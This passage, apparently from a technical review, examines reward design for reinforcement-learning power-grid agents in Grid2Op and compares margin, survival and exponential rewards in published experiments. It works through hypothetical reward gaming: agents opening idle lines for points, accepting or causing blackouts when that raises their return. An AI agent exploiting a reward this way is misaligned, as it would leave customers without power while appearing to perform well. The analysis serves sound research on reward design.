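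The coded total can also rise when the agent's action causes an overload. Suppose a city draws 600 megawatts over two routes of equal length. One is a single line with a reactance of 4 units. The other passes through three substations without customers, which divide it into four lines with a reactance of 1 unit each. All five lines have a limit of 500 megawatts. Each route carries 300 megawatts, so every line is at 0.6 of its limit and the coded total is 3.2. If the agent opens one of the four short lines, the whole route stops carrying power and the long line has to carry 600 megawatts, 1.2 times its limit.

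| | Both routes in service | One short line open |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loading | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Sum of Xf² | 720,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Sum of squared loadings | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| Coded reward | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| Maximum-loading reward | 1.40 | −0.40 |

The sum of Xf² doubles, as the principle allows, but the coded reward rises by a quarter because four idle lines now get the maximum score. It would still rise without the cap, to 3.56. Grid2Op's LinesCapacityReward also rises, from 0.4 to 0.7, because its average still includes the three connected lines that carry nothing.

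In the simulator, the long line would disconnect after a few steps and the city would lose power, so an agent that had learned to look ahead should avoid opening the short line. But some agents rely on the immediate reward. Van der Sar and colleagues describe one from 2019, trained on the coded form, that explores by simulating its most promising actions and taking the one with the highest reward. If those actions included opening the short line, the agent could choose that over leaving the grid alone.

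Replacing the limits with reactances would remove the incentive, but also the reward for useful actions. In the earlier example, splitting a substation ended an overload by changing the flows on the short and long lines from 650 and 250 amperes to 500 and 400. The long line must have 2.6 times the reactance of the short one to produce the original flows. The split therefore raises the reactance-weighted sum by 14 per cent, so an agent rewarded for keeping that sum low would leave the short line overloaded.

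A reward based on energy losses has nearly the same drawback. Van der Sar and colleagues list a 2021 agent whose reward is total consumption divided by total production, minus 0.9. If resistance is proportional to reactance on every line, the flows also come close to minimising losses, so opening a line or splitting a substation almost never improves this reward at the next step. The agent has to learn the value of such actions from their later effects, including a penalty of 1 for game over. Van der Sar and colleagues still report that the agent performed well.

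Many developers don't let the learned policy switch lines freely. Lerousseau notes that RTE's operators rarely disconnect lines except for maintenance and mostly split substations instead. Since 2020, most of the agents that van der Sar and colleagues reviewed have used a fixed rule to reconnect lines as soon as possible. This limits how long an agent can gain reward from an open line, but the summed reward can still hide an overload after a substation split.

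## How the simulator defines a blackout and how an episode's total reward relates to it

An agent that leaves a line overloaded can collect reward from the other lines only until the simulator disconnects the overloaded one. What happens next depends on the rules for protection, reconnection and game over. Those rules, the episode length and the discount factor determine how much reward the agent loses in a blackout.

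### From an overload to a lost line

Grid2Op's documentation describes the order of events in a five-minute step. The simulator loads the next values of production and demand and works out what each generator should produce after any redispatch. It then applies the agent's changes to the connections, along with any maintenance or attack, and calculates the flows. It immediately disconnects any line whose loading exceeds a high threshold, and it also disconnects any line that has been overloaded for too many steps. After any disconnection, it recalculates the flows and checks again, until no more lines go out. The agent receives the new state only after this process ends, so a whole cascade can happen between two of its decisions.

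The settings vary between environments. Grid2Op's source code contains the defaults, and CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), the rules page for that year's robustness competition, lists stricter settings for the contest and easier ones for training.

| Setting | Software default | 2020 competition | Training level 2 | Training level 1 | Training level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps a line may stay overloaded | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | No limit |
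| Loading that disconnects a line at once | 200% | 200% | 250% | 300% | None |
| Steps before such a line can return | 10 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Steps before the agent can act on the same line or substation again | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Even the competition page gives inconsistent limits, with two overloaded steps in its text and three in its list of settings. The 150 per cent threshold that Manczak and colleagues describe matches none of these settings. Survival times from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers report their settings.

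The threshold can determine whether a city keeps its power. Suppose a city draws 1,800 amperes through three parallel lines with equal resistance and reactance. Two have limits of 800 amperes and the third has a limit of 1,000. Lightning disconnects one of the smaller lines, and the other two then carry 900 amperes each, at loadings of 1.125 and 0.9. If the agent doesn't relieve the overloaded line in time, the simulator disconnects it and the last line carries all 1,800 amperes, which is 1.8 times its limit. The simulator disconnects that line in the same step if the threshold is 150 per cent, and the city loses power. At the default of 200 per cent, the city keeps its supply for up to ten more minutes.

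The coded reward for these three lines is 1.52 before the lightning strike and 1.19 after it. When the second line goes out, the reward rises to 2.00, because each disconnected line adds a full point. The agent therefore gets its highest reward in the last ten minutes before the blackout. It can't reconnect the line it has just lost in that time, because the line has to stay out for ten steps.

The agent can normally reconfigure only one substation and switch one line per step, and the simulator replaces an illegal action with a do-nothing action. In the 118-substation environment from 2023, Grid2Op allows three substation changes and three line switches per step, one of each in each area of the grid, because the opponent can attack three lines at once.

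### What ends an episode

According to Grid2Op's documentation, the game is over when a customer or generator loses its connection, the grid splits into separate parts, or the power-flow equations have no solution. An order that the generators can't physically follow also ends the episode.

Some of these events aren't necessarily blackouts. A real grid with N-1 security can lose a generator without anyone losing power. The solver can also fail for reasons unrelated to the grid. A comment in Grid2Op's source code lists the possible causes as a state with no physical solution, an area cut off from the rest of the grid, a voltage collapse, or a calculation method that doesn't find a valid answer. In the last case another solver might succeed, so the same actions could lead to game over with one solver but not another.

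Published descriptions of the rules also differ. Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) write in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* that the simulator ends an episode if the grid violates N-1 security. That would make the rules much stricter, because an agent could no longer give up a backup line to gain reward. But the software's list of conditions that end an episode doesn't include this one, and van der Sar and colleagues describe the rules as "N-0", meaning that the agent only has to manage the current grid, not prepare for the next failure. An opponent gives the agent some reason to prepare, because it disconnects lines.

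### What the simulator leaves out

Grid2Op is designed to represent decisions that people make roughly every minute, and it leaves faster automatic controls to whichever solver the user attaches. The usual solvers calculate steady flows for each step. They don't reproduce the seconds in between, when generators on a real grid can swing against each other and fall out of sync.

On a real grid, frequency (the rate at which the alternating current oscillates) falls when customers draw more power than the stations produce. In the simulator, the production and demand data balance before the episode begins, and the environment adjusts other generators when the agent redispatches one. A growing shortage of power therefore can't lower the frequency.

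Voltage problems have caused real blackouts, but the simulator's protection rules depend only on current. An automatic controller sets the voltages, and the developers say only that they may add protection against voltage violations. Low voltage can end an episode if the solver fails, but it doesn't disconnect a line by itself.

The protection rules also never disconnect a healthy line by mistake or leave an overloaded one in service beyond its allotted time. Random outages and opponents can simulate some equipment errors, but the 14-substation environment used in much of the published work has neither planned maintenance nor an opponent, so it barely tests whether the agent has kept enough backup.

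### Opening every line

The game-over rule prevents the most obvious way to exploit the margin reward. Disconnected lines earn full points, so if the episode continued after a blackout, the best policy would be to open every line. On a 20-line grid, this would earn the maximum 20 points per step while nobody had electricity. RTE's developers use this example when they teach newcomers about the simulator. Under the rule, the episode ends when customers lose supply, which happens before the agent has opened all the lines, and the agent earns nothing for the remaining steps.

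The rule lets an agent open some lines. Connecting 14 substations takes at least 13 lines, so up to seven of the 20 lines could be open without splitting the grid. On the 118-substation grid, up to 69 of the 186 lines could be open. The remaining lines would have to carry all the current without a lasting overload, which may rule out most of these arrangements. But if an arrangement with the maximum number of open lines did work, losing any remaining line would split the grid and end the episode. The agent would lose no reward for this risk unless a line went out.

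The protection against opening every line also depends on a setting that users can change. *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the release notes, describes an option added in version 1.11.0 that lets an episode continue after the agent disconnects a customer or generator. The option is off by default. If a researcher turned it on and kept the margin reward, an agent could disconnect a city to reduce the loading on the lines that had supplied it, then keep collecting a higher reward than before.

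### How survival enters the return

Since the coded reward is never negative, an agent gains by staying in the game. If N is the number of lines and T is the number of steps it survives, its undiscounted return is

return = N × T − sum of squared loadings over all lines and steps

with each loading capped at 1. On a 20-line grid, the agent in effect gets 20 points for every step and loses between 0 and 20 of them according to how heavily loaded the lines are. If two agents keep the same average loading, the one that survives longer has the higher return.

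When their loadings differ, the order can reverse. According to Grid2Op's *Releases*, the 2019 competition scenarios last four weeks, or 8,064 steps. Suppose agent A averages 15 points per step but has a blackout after 7,000 steps, while agent B averages 13 and reaches the end.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps survived | 7,000 | 8,064 |
| Share of the episode completed | 87% | 100% |
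| Points for surviving | 140,000 | 161,280 |
| Points lost to line loading | 35,000 | 56,448 |
| Return | 105,000 | 104,832 |

Agent A has the higher return even though it blacks out the grid almost four days early. If every line were equally loaded, A would be running the lines at 50 per cent of their limits and B at 59 per cent. The difference is modest, and both levels are safe in themselves. A needs about 15 per cent more reward per step than B to make up for this blackout, but it would need less than 4 per cent more if the blackout came one day before the end.

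Training won't necessarily produce agent A, because an agent usually has no reason to accept a blackout if it can keep the same margins without one. The problem arises when actions that raise the margins now also make a blackout more likely later, as can happen when the agent gives up a backup line.

The reward an agent loses in a blackout also depends on when the blackout happens. At 15 points per step, the agent loses nearly 121,000 points if it happens at the beginning of the episode, but at most 4,320 if it happens on the final day, although customers lose the same supply either way. A training reward that only stops at game over lets the agent keep what it has already earned. The 2019 competition avoided this problem by giving zero for any scenario that ended in game over, so Agent A would have scored nothing.

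Grid2Op also includes a reward that measures survival directly. It is zero until the episode ends, then equals the share of steps the agent completed, which would be 0.87 for A and 1 for B. It ranks the two agents correctly but gives no feedback during the episode.

A designer can instead subtract a penalty at game over, but a small penalty may not change which agent has the higher return. Suppose the reward is divided by the number of lines, so that it lies between 0 and 1 per step, and the penalty is 0.5. Agent A normally earns 0.75 per step, so the penalty cancels less than five minutes of its reward. Its return would be 5,249.5, still higher than B's 5,241.6. The penalty would have to exceed 8.4 to reverse the order in this example, and a larger amount if A's margins were better.

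### How discounting shortens the agent's view

The comparison so far counts every step equally, but most agents discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward one day away counts for about 5.5 per cent of its value. If the reward is the same at every step, the first day therefore contributes 94.5 per cent of the total discounted reward over an infinite horizon. Agent A's blackout at step 7,000 has practically no effect on its discounted return measured from the start of the episode.

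It is possible to work out how far away a blackout has to be before the agent would accept it. Suppose a risky policy earns a points per step for k steps and then causes a blackout, while a safe one earns b points per step indefinitely. Their discounted returns are

risky return = a(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

safe return = b / (1 − γ)

The risky policy has the higher return when γᵏ is less than 1 − b/a. For a = 15 and b = 13, this happens when the blackout is more than about 200 steps away if γ is 0.99. An agent that maximised this return would accept a guaranteed blackout 17 hours from now in exchange for 15 per cent more reward until then. If γ is 0.999, the blackout would have to be about a week away.

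A higher discount factor thus makes the margin reward agree better with survival, at least on a simulated grid where a bad choice can take days to cause trouble. But it also makes learning harder, because the agent has to estimate the effects of its actions over many more steps. Adding a small blackout penalty makes little difference. At 0.75 points per step and γ = 0.99, an agent that survives collects a discounted future reward of 75 points, so a penalty of 0.5 raises its loss from an immediate blackout by less than 1 per cent.

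### Steps when nobody asks the agent

Activation thresholds complicate this calculation because hours or days may pass between the agent's decisions. Van der Sar and colleagues credit Yoon and colleagues, who won a 2020 competition, with pointing out that this makes the task a semi-Markov decision problem, in which the time between decisions varies.

The designer then has to choose whether to apply the discount each time the program calls the agent or at each simulator step. Suppose the program calls the agent 50 times in a week of 2,016 simulator steps. With γ = 0.99, an event at the end of the week keeps about 60 per cent of its weight if the discount applies once per call, but only about two billionths if it applies at every simulator step. Two developers could therefore report the same discount factor but train agents with very different horizons.

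The designer also has to decide whether to add up or discard the rewards from the steps in between. Adding them up keeps the link between the return and survival time. Discarding them means the agent earns points only when the grid is in trouble. For example, an agent that fixed an overload properly would get 12 points and then nothing until the next problem, while one that left the fullest line just above the threshold could collect 10 points at every step. The second agent would earn more by keeping the grid near its limits, which is the opposite of what the margin reward is supposed to encourage.

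### When ending the episode pays

The reward encourages an agent to avoid a blackout only if the remaining rewards add up to more than the agent would get by ending the episode. If rewards are mostly negative, most extra steps lower the return, and the agent can learn to cause a blackout early.

Lerousseau's original margin reward, a negative sum, gives −7.2 per step when 20 lines are at 0.6 of their limits, which adds up to −58,061 over four weeks. An agent that blacked out the grid after an hour would get only −86, a better return unless game over carried a large penalty. The coded form adds 1 for each line, which raises the reward to 12.8 per step, so the full episode earns 103,219 points and the one-hour episode 154.

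The maximum-loading reward from the previous section can still have this problem, since it is negative whenever a line is overloaded. At a loading of 1.2, the agent gets −0.4 per step. Under the normal rules this can't last, because the simulator soon disconnects the line. But at training level 0, which CodaLab suggests as a place to start training, overloads never disconnect lines. A hundred steps at 1.2 would then total −40, four times the size of the smallest game-over penalty that developers have combined with this reward. An agent that couldn't remove the overload would get a higher total reward by cutting off a customer and ending the episode.

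Positive rewards can have the same effect if a blackout earns more than survival. In the 2023 environment, an agent can issue an alert before an attack to warn that it wouldn't cope with losing a particular line. The alert reward in Grid2Op gives 2 points if the opponent then attacks that line and game over follows within 12 steps. An agent that issues no alert and survives the attack gets 1 point. If attacks came once a day and γ were 0.99, surviving all future attacks would add only about 0.06 points. An agent trained on this reward alone could therefore gain by predicting a blackout and then letting it happen. The developers warn that the reward rates only the alerts, and that the competitions separately impose a heavy penalty for game over.

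### How the competition prices a blackout

From 2020, the competitions stopped ranking agents by their margins. CodaLab's rules for the robustness track convert each scenario into a cost. While the grid is running, the operator pays for the energy lost in the lines and for any redispatch:

cost per step = price × (energy lost + 2 × energy redispatched)

The factor of 2 is there because the operator has to pay both the producer that increases its output and the one that reduces it. After game over, the cost for each remaining step is

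cost per step = price × demand not supplied × β

where β is greater than 1. Since demand is far larger than the losses or the redispatched energy, a blackout soon outweighs any saving in running costs.

The organisers then convert the total cost into a score from −100 to 100. An agent that fails immediately in every scenario gets −100, and one that does nothing gets 0. Finishing every scenario with normal energy losses gives 80. A score of 100 also requires cutting those losses by a fifth, which the organisers think is probably impossible in most scenarios. If a do-nothing agent would finish a scenario, another agent that finishes it gets 0 unless it lowers the costs.

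Suppose that demand and price are constant, losses are 2 per cent of demand, β is 2, and an agent that does nothing fails halfway through a week. An agent that lasts three-quarters of the week would then score 40. An agent that finishes the scenario gets another 10 points for cutting losses by 10 per cent, as many as an agent that fails would get for surviving ten and a half hours longer. But those extra hours without a blackout reduce the underlying costs by about 60 times as much as the cut in losses does. The organisers chose this scale to reward efficient operation as well as survival.

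Even so, the score tracks survival much more closely than the margin return. If the four-week example were scored the same way, agent A would score about 68 and agent B about 80, whereas the margin return puts A ahead. These scores assume that doing nothing lasts 847 steps, the average for Zetto and colleagues. They also again assume constant demand and ignore small differences in running costs.

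The score doesn't measure blackout risk. It charges for lost demand until the scenario ends, so a blackout an hour before the end adds the price of one hour's supply, while the same blackout on the first day adds the price of almost a week's. According to the CodaLab page, real grids restart, and the wider economic damage can exceed the price of the missing electricity. Agents also didn't have to train on this score, and the page's example of how to choose a training reward selects L2RPNReward.

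## Experiments that compare margin rewards with survival

In theory, an agent can earn more margin reward and still black out the grid sooner. Testing whether trained agents do this requires training similar agents on different rewards and comparing how long they survive. Van der Sar and colleagues did this on the 14-substation grid with six rewards, including the coded form and a constant reward for staying alive. Agents trained on these two rewards survived almost equally well.

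### Six rewards for the same agent

The agent learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. When a line exceeds 95 per cent of its limit, the agent receives the state of the grid and picks one of 133 substation arrangements, without simulating the future. Each agent trained for 100,000 of these decisions, with a discount factor of 0.99. For each reward, the researchers trained five agents from different random starting points and tested them on four-week scenarios held out from training.

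The margin reward was divided by the number of lines, and 0.5 was deducted at game over. A variant added 500 points for finishing the episode and deducted 300 for a blackout. The constant reward gave 1 for each step survived and 0 at game over. The other three rewards were the maximum-loading, exponential and energy-loss rewards. The last column of the table comes from a repeat of the experiment with two training settings changed: the algorithm reused each batch of experience 15 times instead of 5, and it earned a small bonus for varying its actions.

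| Training reward | Episodes completed | Steps survived | Steps with an overload | Episodes completed, changed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 78.6% | 87.31% | 0.008% | 70.8% |
| Margin with large bonus and penalty | 81.0% | 89.09% | 0.010% | 69.9% |
| Constant | 78.4% | 87.83% | 0.009% | 71.0% |
| Maximum loading | 74.8% | 86.09% | 0.016% | 71.4% |
| Exponential | 75.6% | 86.46% | 0.015% | 71.8% |
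| Energy losses | 71.6% | 84.49% | 0.012% | 70.4% |

An agent that did nothing completed no episodes and survived 20.9 per cent of the steps, so the agents learned something useful from all six rewards. Manczak and colleagues had expected the margin reward to work better than a constant one, but these results do not support that.

The differences between rewards are probably too small to interpret. The percentages are consistent with about 100 test scenarios, or 500 runs per reward, in which case the gap between the margin and constant rewards is a single run. Even if the 500 runs were independent, the margin of error on that gap would be about 5 percentage points either way. The actual error is larger because each agent repeats its mistakes across scenarios. The ranking also changed with the training settings. The margin reward with the large bonus and penalty came first in the main experiment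 and last in the repeat.

The effects of other design choices also depended on the settings. Showing the agent only the line loadings raised the share of completed episodes from 78.6 to 92.8 per cent with the main settings but lowered it from 70.8 to 66.2 per cent with the changed ones. An advantage of a few percentage points for one reward could easily disappear when the settings change.

An agent earns much of the margin reward just by surviving, which makes the near-tie between the margin and constant rewards less surprising. In the earlier example, an agent that earned 0.75 per step could expect 75 points of discounted future reward. A substation split that raised this to 77 would be worthwhile only if it added less than about 2.6 percentage points to the chance of an immediate blackout. If the added risk were larger, both rewards would favour not splitting the substation.

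A 2 per cent chance of a blackout each time someone reconfigures a substation would still be intolerable on a real grid. Based on this experiment, the margin reward is unlikely to lead to far more blackouts than the constant reward on this small grid, but the results aren't precise enough to rule out a modest increase.

### Training and testing under attack

Van der Sar and colleagues also trained agents with the changed settings against an opponent that disconnected lines. They then tested these agents with and without attacks.

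| Training reward | Episodes completed without attacks | Steps survived without attacks | Steps with an overload, without attacks | Steps survived under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 35.4% | 57.89% | 0.041% | 5.74% |
| Margin with large bonus and penalty | 21.1% | 44.93% | 0.111% | 5.68% |
| Constant | 48.0% | 68.69% | 0.033% | 5.48% |
| Maximum loading | 26.2% | 46.07% | 0.091% | 5.88% |
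| Exponential | 58.2% | 74.19% | 0.023% | 5.97% |
| Energy losses | 35.8% | 57.21% | 0.060% | 5.51% |

Without attacks, the margin reward did clearly worse than the constant reward and much worse than the exponential one. These are the largest differences between rewards in the study. The treatment of disconnected lines might explain part of this, since the exponential reward penalises them and the margin reward gives them full points, but the constant reward also ignores them and still did better than the margin reward. With only five agents per reward, one or two that learned badly could also account for much of the gap.

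Training against the opponent made the agents worse at running an undisturbed grid. The changed settings explain only a small part of this. They lowered the margin agents' completion rate from 78.6 to 70.8 per cent, and it fell further to 35.4 per cent with the opponent added. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues found the opposite on a five-substation grid, where agents trained against an opponent learned sooner, on average, to complete every scenario. The effect seems to depend on the grid and on how severe the attacks are.

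None of the agents completed an episode under attack. Agents trained against the opponent lasted 37 to 40 hours on average with every reward, and the constant reward gave the shortest average. Agents trained without an opponent lasted 29 to 33 hours. An agent that did nothing lasted 13 hours, and a search that simulated every available action lasted 61. Van der Sar and colleagues mention that other researchers found the grid almost impossible to operate with some lines out. If that is also true of the lines attacked here, a better reward could not have helped much.

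The researchers later combined the design choices that had worked best against the opponent and trained the resulting agent for 500,000 decisions. It survived 8.65 per cent of the steps with the exponential reward and 7.88 per cent, about five hours less, with the margin reward. But the researchers had chosen the exponential reward because of its results on the same test scenarios, which gives it some advantage in this comparison.

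Among agents trained against the opponent, those whose game-over penalty was raised from 0.5 to 300 had the lowest completion rate. One possible reason is that such a large penalty makes learning harder. An agent that normally earns less than 1 point per step has to predict occasional losses of 300, and when an opponent causes most blackouts, these losses are weak evidence of how good the agent's own decisions were.

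### Fewer overloads but more blackouts

The greedy search that lasted 61 hours under attack used no learning. Whenever a line exceeded 95 per cent of its limit, the search simulated each of the 133 actions one step ahead and took the one that gave the lowest maximum loading. Without attacks, it completed every episode, while the PPO agents trained on the margin reward completed 78.6 per cent. But the PPO agents had an overloaded line in 0.008 per cent of steps, compared with 0.014 per cent for the greedy search.

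These percentages must refer to the steps that an agent survived, because the do-nothing agent under attack had overloads in 4.1 per cent of steps but survived only 1.9 per cent of the episode. Across 100 four-week episodes, the greedy search therefore had roughly 110 overloaded steps and no blackouts, while the PPO agents had about 56 overloaded steps and 21 blackouts.

This is partly because overloads are no longer counted after a blackout. The PPO agents tended to fail at difficult moments, so their counts left out any overloads later in the episode. The greedy search survived those periods, and its count included every overload in them. An agent can therefore have a lower overload count because it failed.

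A short overload is also harmless in the simulator if the agent fixes it before the line disconnects. The PPO agents' failures must have developed quickly, because even if all 56 of their overloaded steps came from failed episodes, they would average fewer than three steps, or 15 minutes, per blackout. Some of these blackouts may have followed an action that set off a cascade within a single step. The greedy search would usually have detected such a cascade when it simulated the action.

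Overloads were a much better guide to survival among the agents trained against the opponent. When these agents ran the grid without attacks, the six rewards came in the same order whether ranked by fewest overloaded steps or by longest survival. The share of overloaded steps ranged from 0.023 to 0.111 per cent, a nearly fivefold difference. So overloads can separate good agents from poor ones, but they are less reliable for choosing between agents that rarely have any.

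These results don't directly compare margins with blackouts, because van der Sar and colleagues don't report how much margin each agent kept. A grid can have small margins on many lines without an overload, or one overloaded line and large margins on the other lines. The greedy search could also use simulation, and it took about 370 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 milliseconds for PPO. A fairer test of the reward would use two greedy searches, one that maximised the coded margin reward and one that minimised the highest loading. Any difference in survival would then come from the quantity they optimised.

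### Tree search with six rewards

Zetto and colleagues compared rewards for an agent that plans several moves ahead. When a line exceeds 98 per cent of its limit, the agent runs up to 250 simulations to build a tree of possible actions and their consequences. A neural network then learns to imitate the search's choices. The researchers trained four agents per reward, for up to 40 million simulator steps, and averaged the best survival each reached during training.

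| Reward | Formula for one step | Best average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1 if the grid is running, 0 at game over or for an illegal action | 7,937 steps (98.43%) |
| Exponential | exp(−u − 0.5k) | 7,486 steps (92.83%) |
| Energy losses | consumption ÷ production − 0.9 | 6,705 steps (83%) |
| Composite | 30 × cost score + 200 × overload score + 20 × layout score + 3 × capacity score | 4,484 steps (56%) |
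| Maximum loading | 2 − x_max | Not stated |
| Maximum loading with penalties | 2 − x_max − penalty + bonus | Not stated |

Here u and k mean the same as before, except that Zetto and colleagues subtract 0.5 from each overloaded line's loading before adding the loadings up. With one line at 1.2 and none disconnected, their reward is 0.50 instead of 0.30. The subtraction also removes a sudden drop in the reward at the loading limit. The two studies therefore tested slightly different exponential rewards.

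The survival reward kept the grid running 451 steps (about a day and a half) longer than the exponential one. Its results were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 515 steps across scenarios compared with 1,323. Zetto and colleagues argue that rewards based on loading misdirect the search. A good plan may have to raise some loadings for a while, and the search may discard it if the reward falls too soon.

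This is plausible, but their method also favours the survival reward. The reward only affects which branches the search explores. When the search ends, the agent takes the action whose branch survived for the most steps, and the neural network learns from that choice. All six agents therefore trained towards survival, whatever their reward. The exponential reward could guide the search badly, but it couldn't make the agent choose a branch with better margins over one that lasted longer.

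The composite reward may have performed poorly more because of its size than its content. The search chooses which branch to explore next by adding each branch's average reward to a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. If the rewards are in the hundreds and the bonus is around 1, the bonus has almost no effect, and the search keeps returning to the branches that looked good at first. Zetto and colleagues do not mention rescaling the rewards, so this may have happened with the composite reward, which has weights of up to 200. The component that rewards spare capacity across all lines, which most resembles the margin reward, has a weight of only 3.

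Zetto and colleagues report only training curves for the two rewards based on maximum loading, but they say the survival reward outperformed the plain version. The version with penalties deducts 1 point when the highest loading is above 0.8, and the deduction rises in stages to 5 points when a line is overloaded. It also adds 0.1 for doing nothing. At a loading of 0.92, the agent gets −0.92 before any bonus. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues warn against mostly negative rewards because an agent can then score higher by blacking out early, but in this study, choosing the final agent by survival time would have prevented that.

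Percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable. Both used a 14-substation grid and four-week episodes, but an agent that did nothing survived 20.9 per cent of the steps in the study by van der Sar and colleagues and 10.5 per cent in the study by Zetto and colleagues. The studies' scenarios or settings must have differed.

### Rules that make the choice of reward less important

In both studies, the program called the agent only when a line was almost full. This kept the agent from rearranging a safe grid to gain a little more margin, a situation in which a misleading reward would have the most chances to do harm. When a line's loading is above 0.95, most rewards would lead the agent to relieve that line.

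Van der Sar and colleagues tested several activation thresholds with the margin reward. With a threshold of 0.99 in both training and testing, the agents completed 92.6 per cent of episodes and used about 14 different substation arrangements. With a threshold of 0.8, they completed 13 per cent and used about 77. Longer training did not eliminate this difference. Changing the threshold thus affected completion rates far more than changing the reward did in the main experiment, where they ranged from 71.6 to 81 per cent.

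The low threshold may have failed because it gave the agents more chances to make a mistake, or because the margin reward encouraged changes that the grid didn't need. Repeating the test with the constant reward would help to tell these explanations apart. If agents trained on it also completed about 13 per cent of episodes, the margin reward would probably not be the cause.

Marchesini and colleagues found a similar effect in RL2Grid. When they added a rule to take no action while every line was below 95 per cent of its limit, average survival for PPO on the 14-substation grid rose from 74 to 99 per cent of the episode. For DQN, an older algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action, it rose from 7 to 86 per cent.

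Disconnected lines posed less of a problem in these experiments than they could elsewhere. The PPO agents of van der Sar and colleagues could split substations but not switch lines, so they could not directly open a line to earn full points for it. A separate rule reconnected lines when a simulation showed that this would help. Without an opponent, the rule acted less than once in 200 episodes for the trained agents. Under attack, it acted three or four times per episode and roughly doubled the survival of agents trained without an opponent, from 2.4 to 4.7 per cent of steps. An agent that controlled the lines itself would have to decide whether to reconnect a line and lose some of the reward for leaving it idle, which these experiments did not test.

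The results also come from a small grid. Masking gets worse as the number of lines grows, so a reward that performs about as well as survival on 20 lines might perform worse on 186.

### The case for dense rewards on larger grids

Feedback at every step may also matter most on larger grids, because an agent there has tens of thousands of actions to choose from and a constant reward gives it little information about each one.

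*Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (2021), which describes one of the two winning agents from the 2019 competition, argues for a reward that falls as lines fill up. It claims that tying the reward to the state of the grid makes it easier to learn how much future reward to expect from each state, and that maximising this reward leads to the same outcome as rewarding survival alone. The first claim is reasonable, but the second holds only if better margins never shorten the agent's survival, which the reward can't guarantee.

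This agent also struggled despite dense feedback. It learned very slowly, and most scenarios failed after about 100 steps, because a risky arrangement usually led to overloads within five steps. The developers therefore began training with lenient limits and tightened them in stages. Van der Sar and colleagues tried a similar approach with the margin reward. Their agent completed 81.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 78.6 per cent under ordinary training, and training took 15 to 20 per cent less time.

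Developers of agents for larger grids have mostly chosen dense rewards. The only agent trained on plain survival in van der Sar and colleagues' review worked on the 14-substation grid. An agent with the energy-loss reward won the first competition of 2020, on 36 substations, and one with the exponential reward won in 2022, on 118. An agent with the composite reward that did so badly with tree search came third in both tracks of the second 2020 competition, on 36 and 118 substations. These agents also used simulations, hand-written rules and carefully chosen actions, so their success doesn't show that their rewards were better than survival would have been.

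The evidence is weaker for the squared-margin reward itself. The nearest example on a larger grid is the 2020 agent that came third in the competition on 36 substations. It added a deduction for overloads to the coded form, so its developers evidently did not want to rely on that form alone.

Marchesini and colleagues provide indirect evidence for rewarding margins. Their reward combines survival, line margins and operating costs, and they tried weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for each. For topology actions, the best combination gave margins a weight of 0.3 and survival 0.1. But they did not try a weight of zero, so the search doesn't show that the margin term was necessary. They also chose a discount factor of 0.9, which favours any reward that responds immediately, because a reward one hour away keeps only 28 per cent of its value. Their margin term is linear, becomes negative for overloads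 and penalises disconnected lines, so it avoids several faults of the coded form.

Even with this reward, the best PPO agents survived only 29 per cent of the episode on the grid with 36 substations and 28 per cent on the one with 118. On grids this difficult, an untrained agent fails so often that survival alone gives it plenty of feedback. Dense rewards may become more useful later, when blackouts are rare and the agent could run the grid for weeks without learning anything from a constant reward.

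### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested whether the squared-margin reward tracks blackouts by measuring both repeatedly during training. If the agent kept improving its margins after blackouts had stopped falling, or while they were rising, the reward would no longer be a useful guide.

Marchesini and colleagues come closest to comparing margins with survival. They plot survival, total margin and overloads during training, and report that successful agents tend to maximise line margins. But they don't adjust total margin for episode length, so it grows with survival time, and the two curves would rise together even if better margins did nothing to prevent blackouts. The agents were also trained partly on margins, so it isn't surprising that the successful ones had larger margins.

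Van der Sar and colleagues plot survival and average episode reward for each of their six rewards, but each agent's reward curve uses the formula that agent was trained on. The curves therefore show how well each agent learned its own task, not how much margin the constant-reward agents kept or whether the margin-trained agents gave up survival for more margin.

In a better experiment, researchers would train agents on the coded form, the documented form, the constant reward and the maximum-loading reward, using the same algorithm and the same number of decisions. They would save copies of each agent at regular intervals and start every copy from the same stored grid states, some quiet and some close to overload. For each start, they would record the average margin reward over the next hour and whether a blackout followed within a week. Because every agent would begin in the same states,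 an agent that failed early could not improve its results by missing the difficult periods. If a blackout came within the first hour, the remaining steps would count as zero margin, and the researchers could also report those cases separately.

The experiments should also vary the rules, running each agent with activation thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95, and with and without control over the lines, to show whether the rules protect it from a misleading reward. At the end of each hour, the researchers could disconnect each line in turn and count how many of these outages led to a blackout. This would reveal whether an agent had improved its margins by giving up backup lines, even if no line failed during the week.

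The experiment would need many more agents than the existing studies used. Researchers would need about 900 independent runs per reward to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in completed episodes from 85 to 80 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Five agents with 100 scenarios each provide 500 runs that are not independent. Twenty or more agents per reward would be a reasonable start on the 14-substation grid, where a training run without an opponent took van der Sar and colleagues six to eight hours. Results from this small grid may not carry over to the 36- and 118-substation grids, where masking is worse and the case for dense rewards is stronger, but testing those grids would take far more computing time.

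## What cascade models say about loading and blackout risk

Power engineers estimate the risk of very large blackouts with cascade models, which take a state of the grid, disconnect a few lines and calculate how far the failures spread. Researchers have run these models at many levels of loading, so the results provide a separate test of whether more margin means less blackout risk. It does so fairly reliably when all the loadings rise or fall together, but much less reliably when power moves from some lines to others, which is most of what an agent can do.

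### Estimating risk from simulated outages

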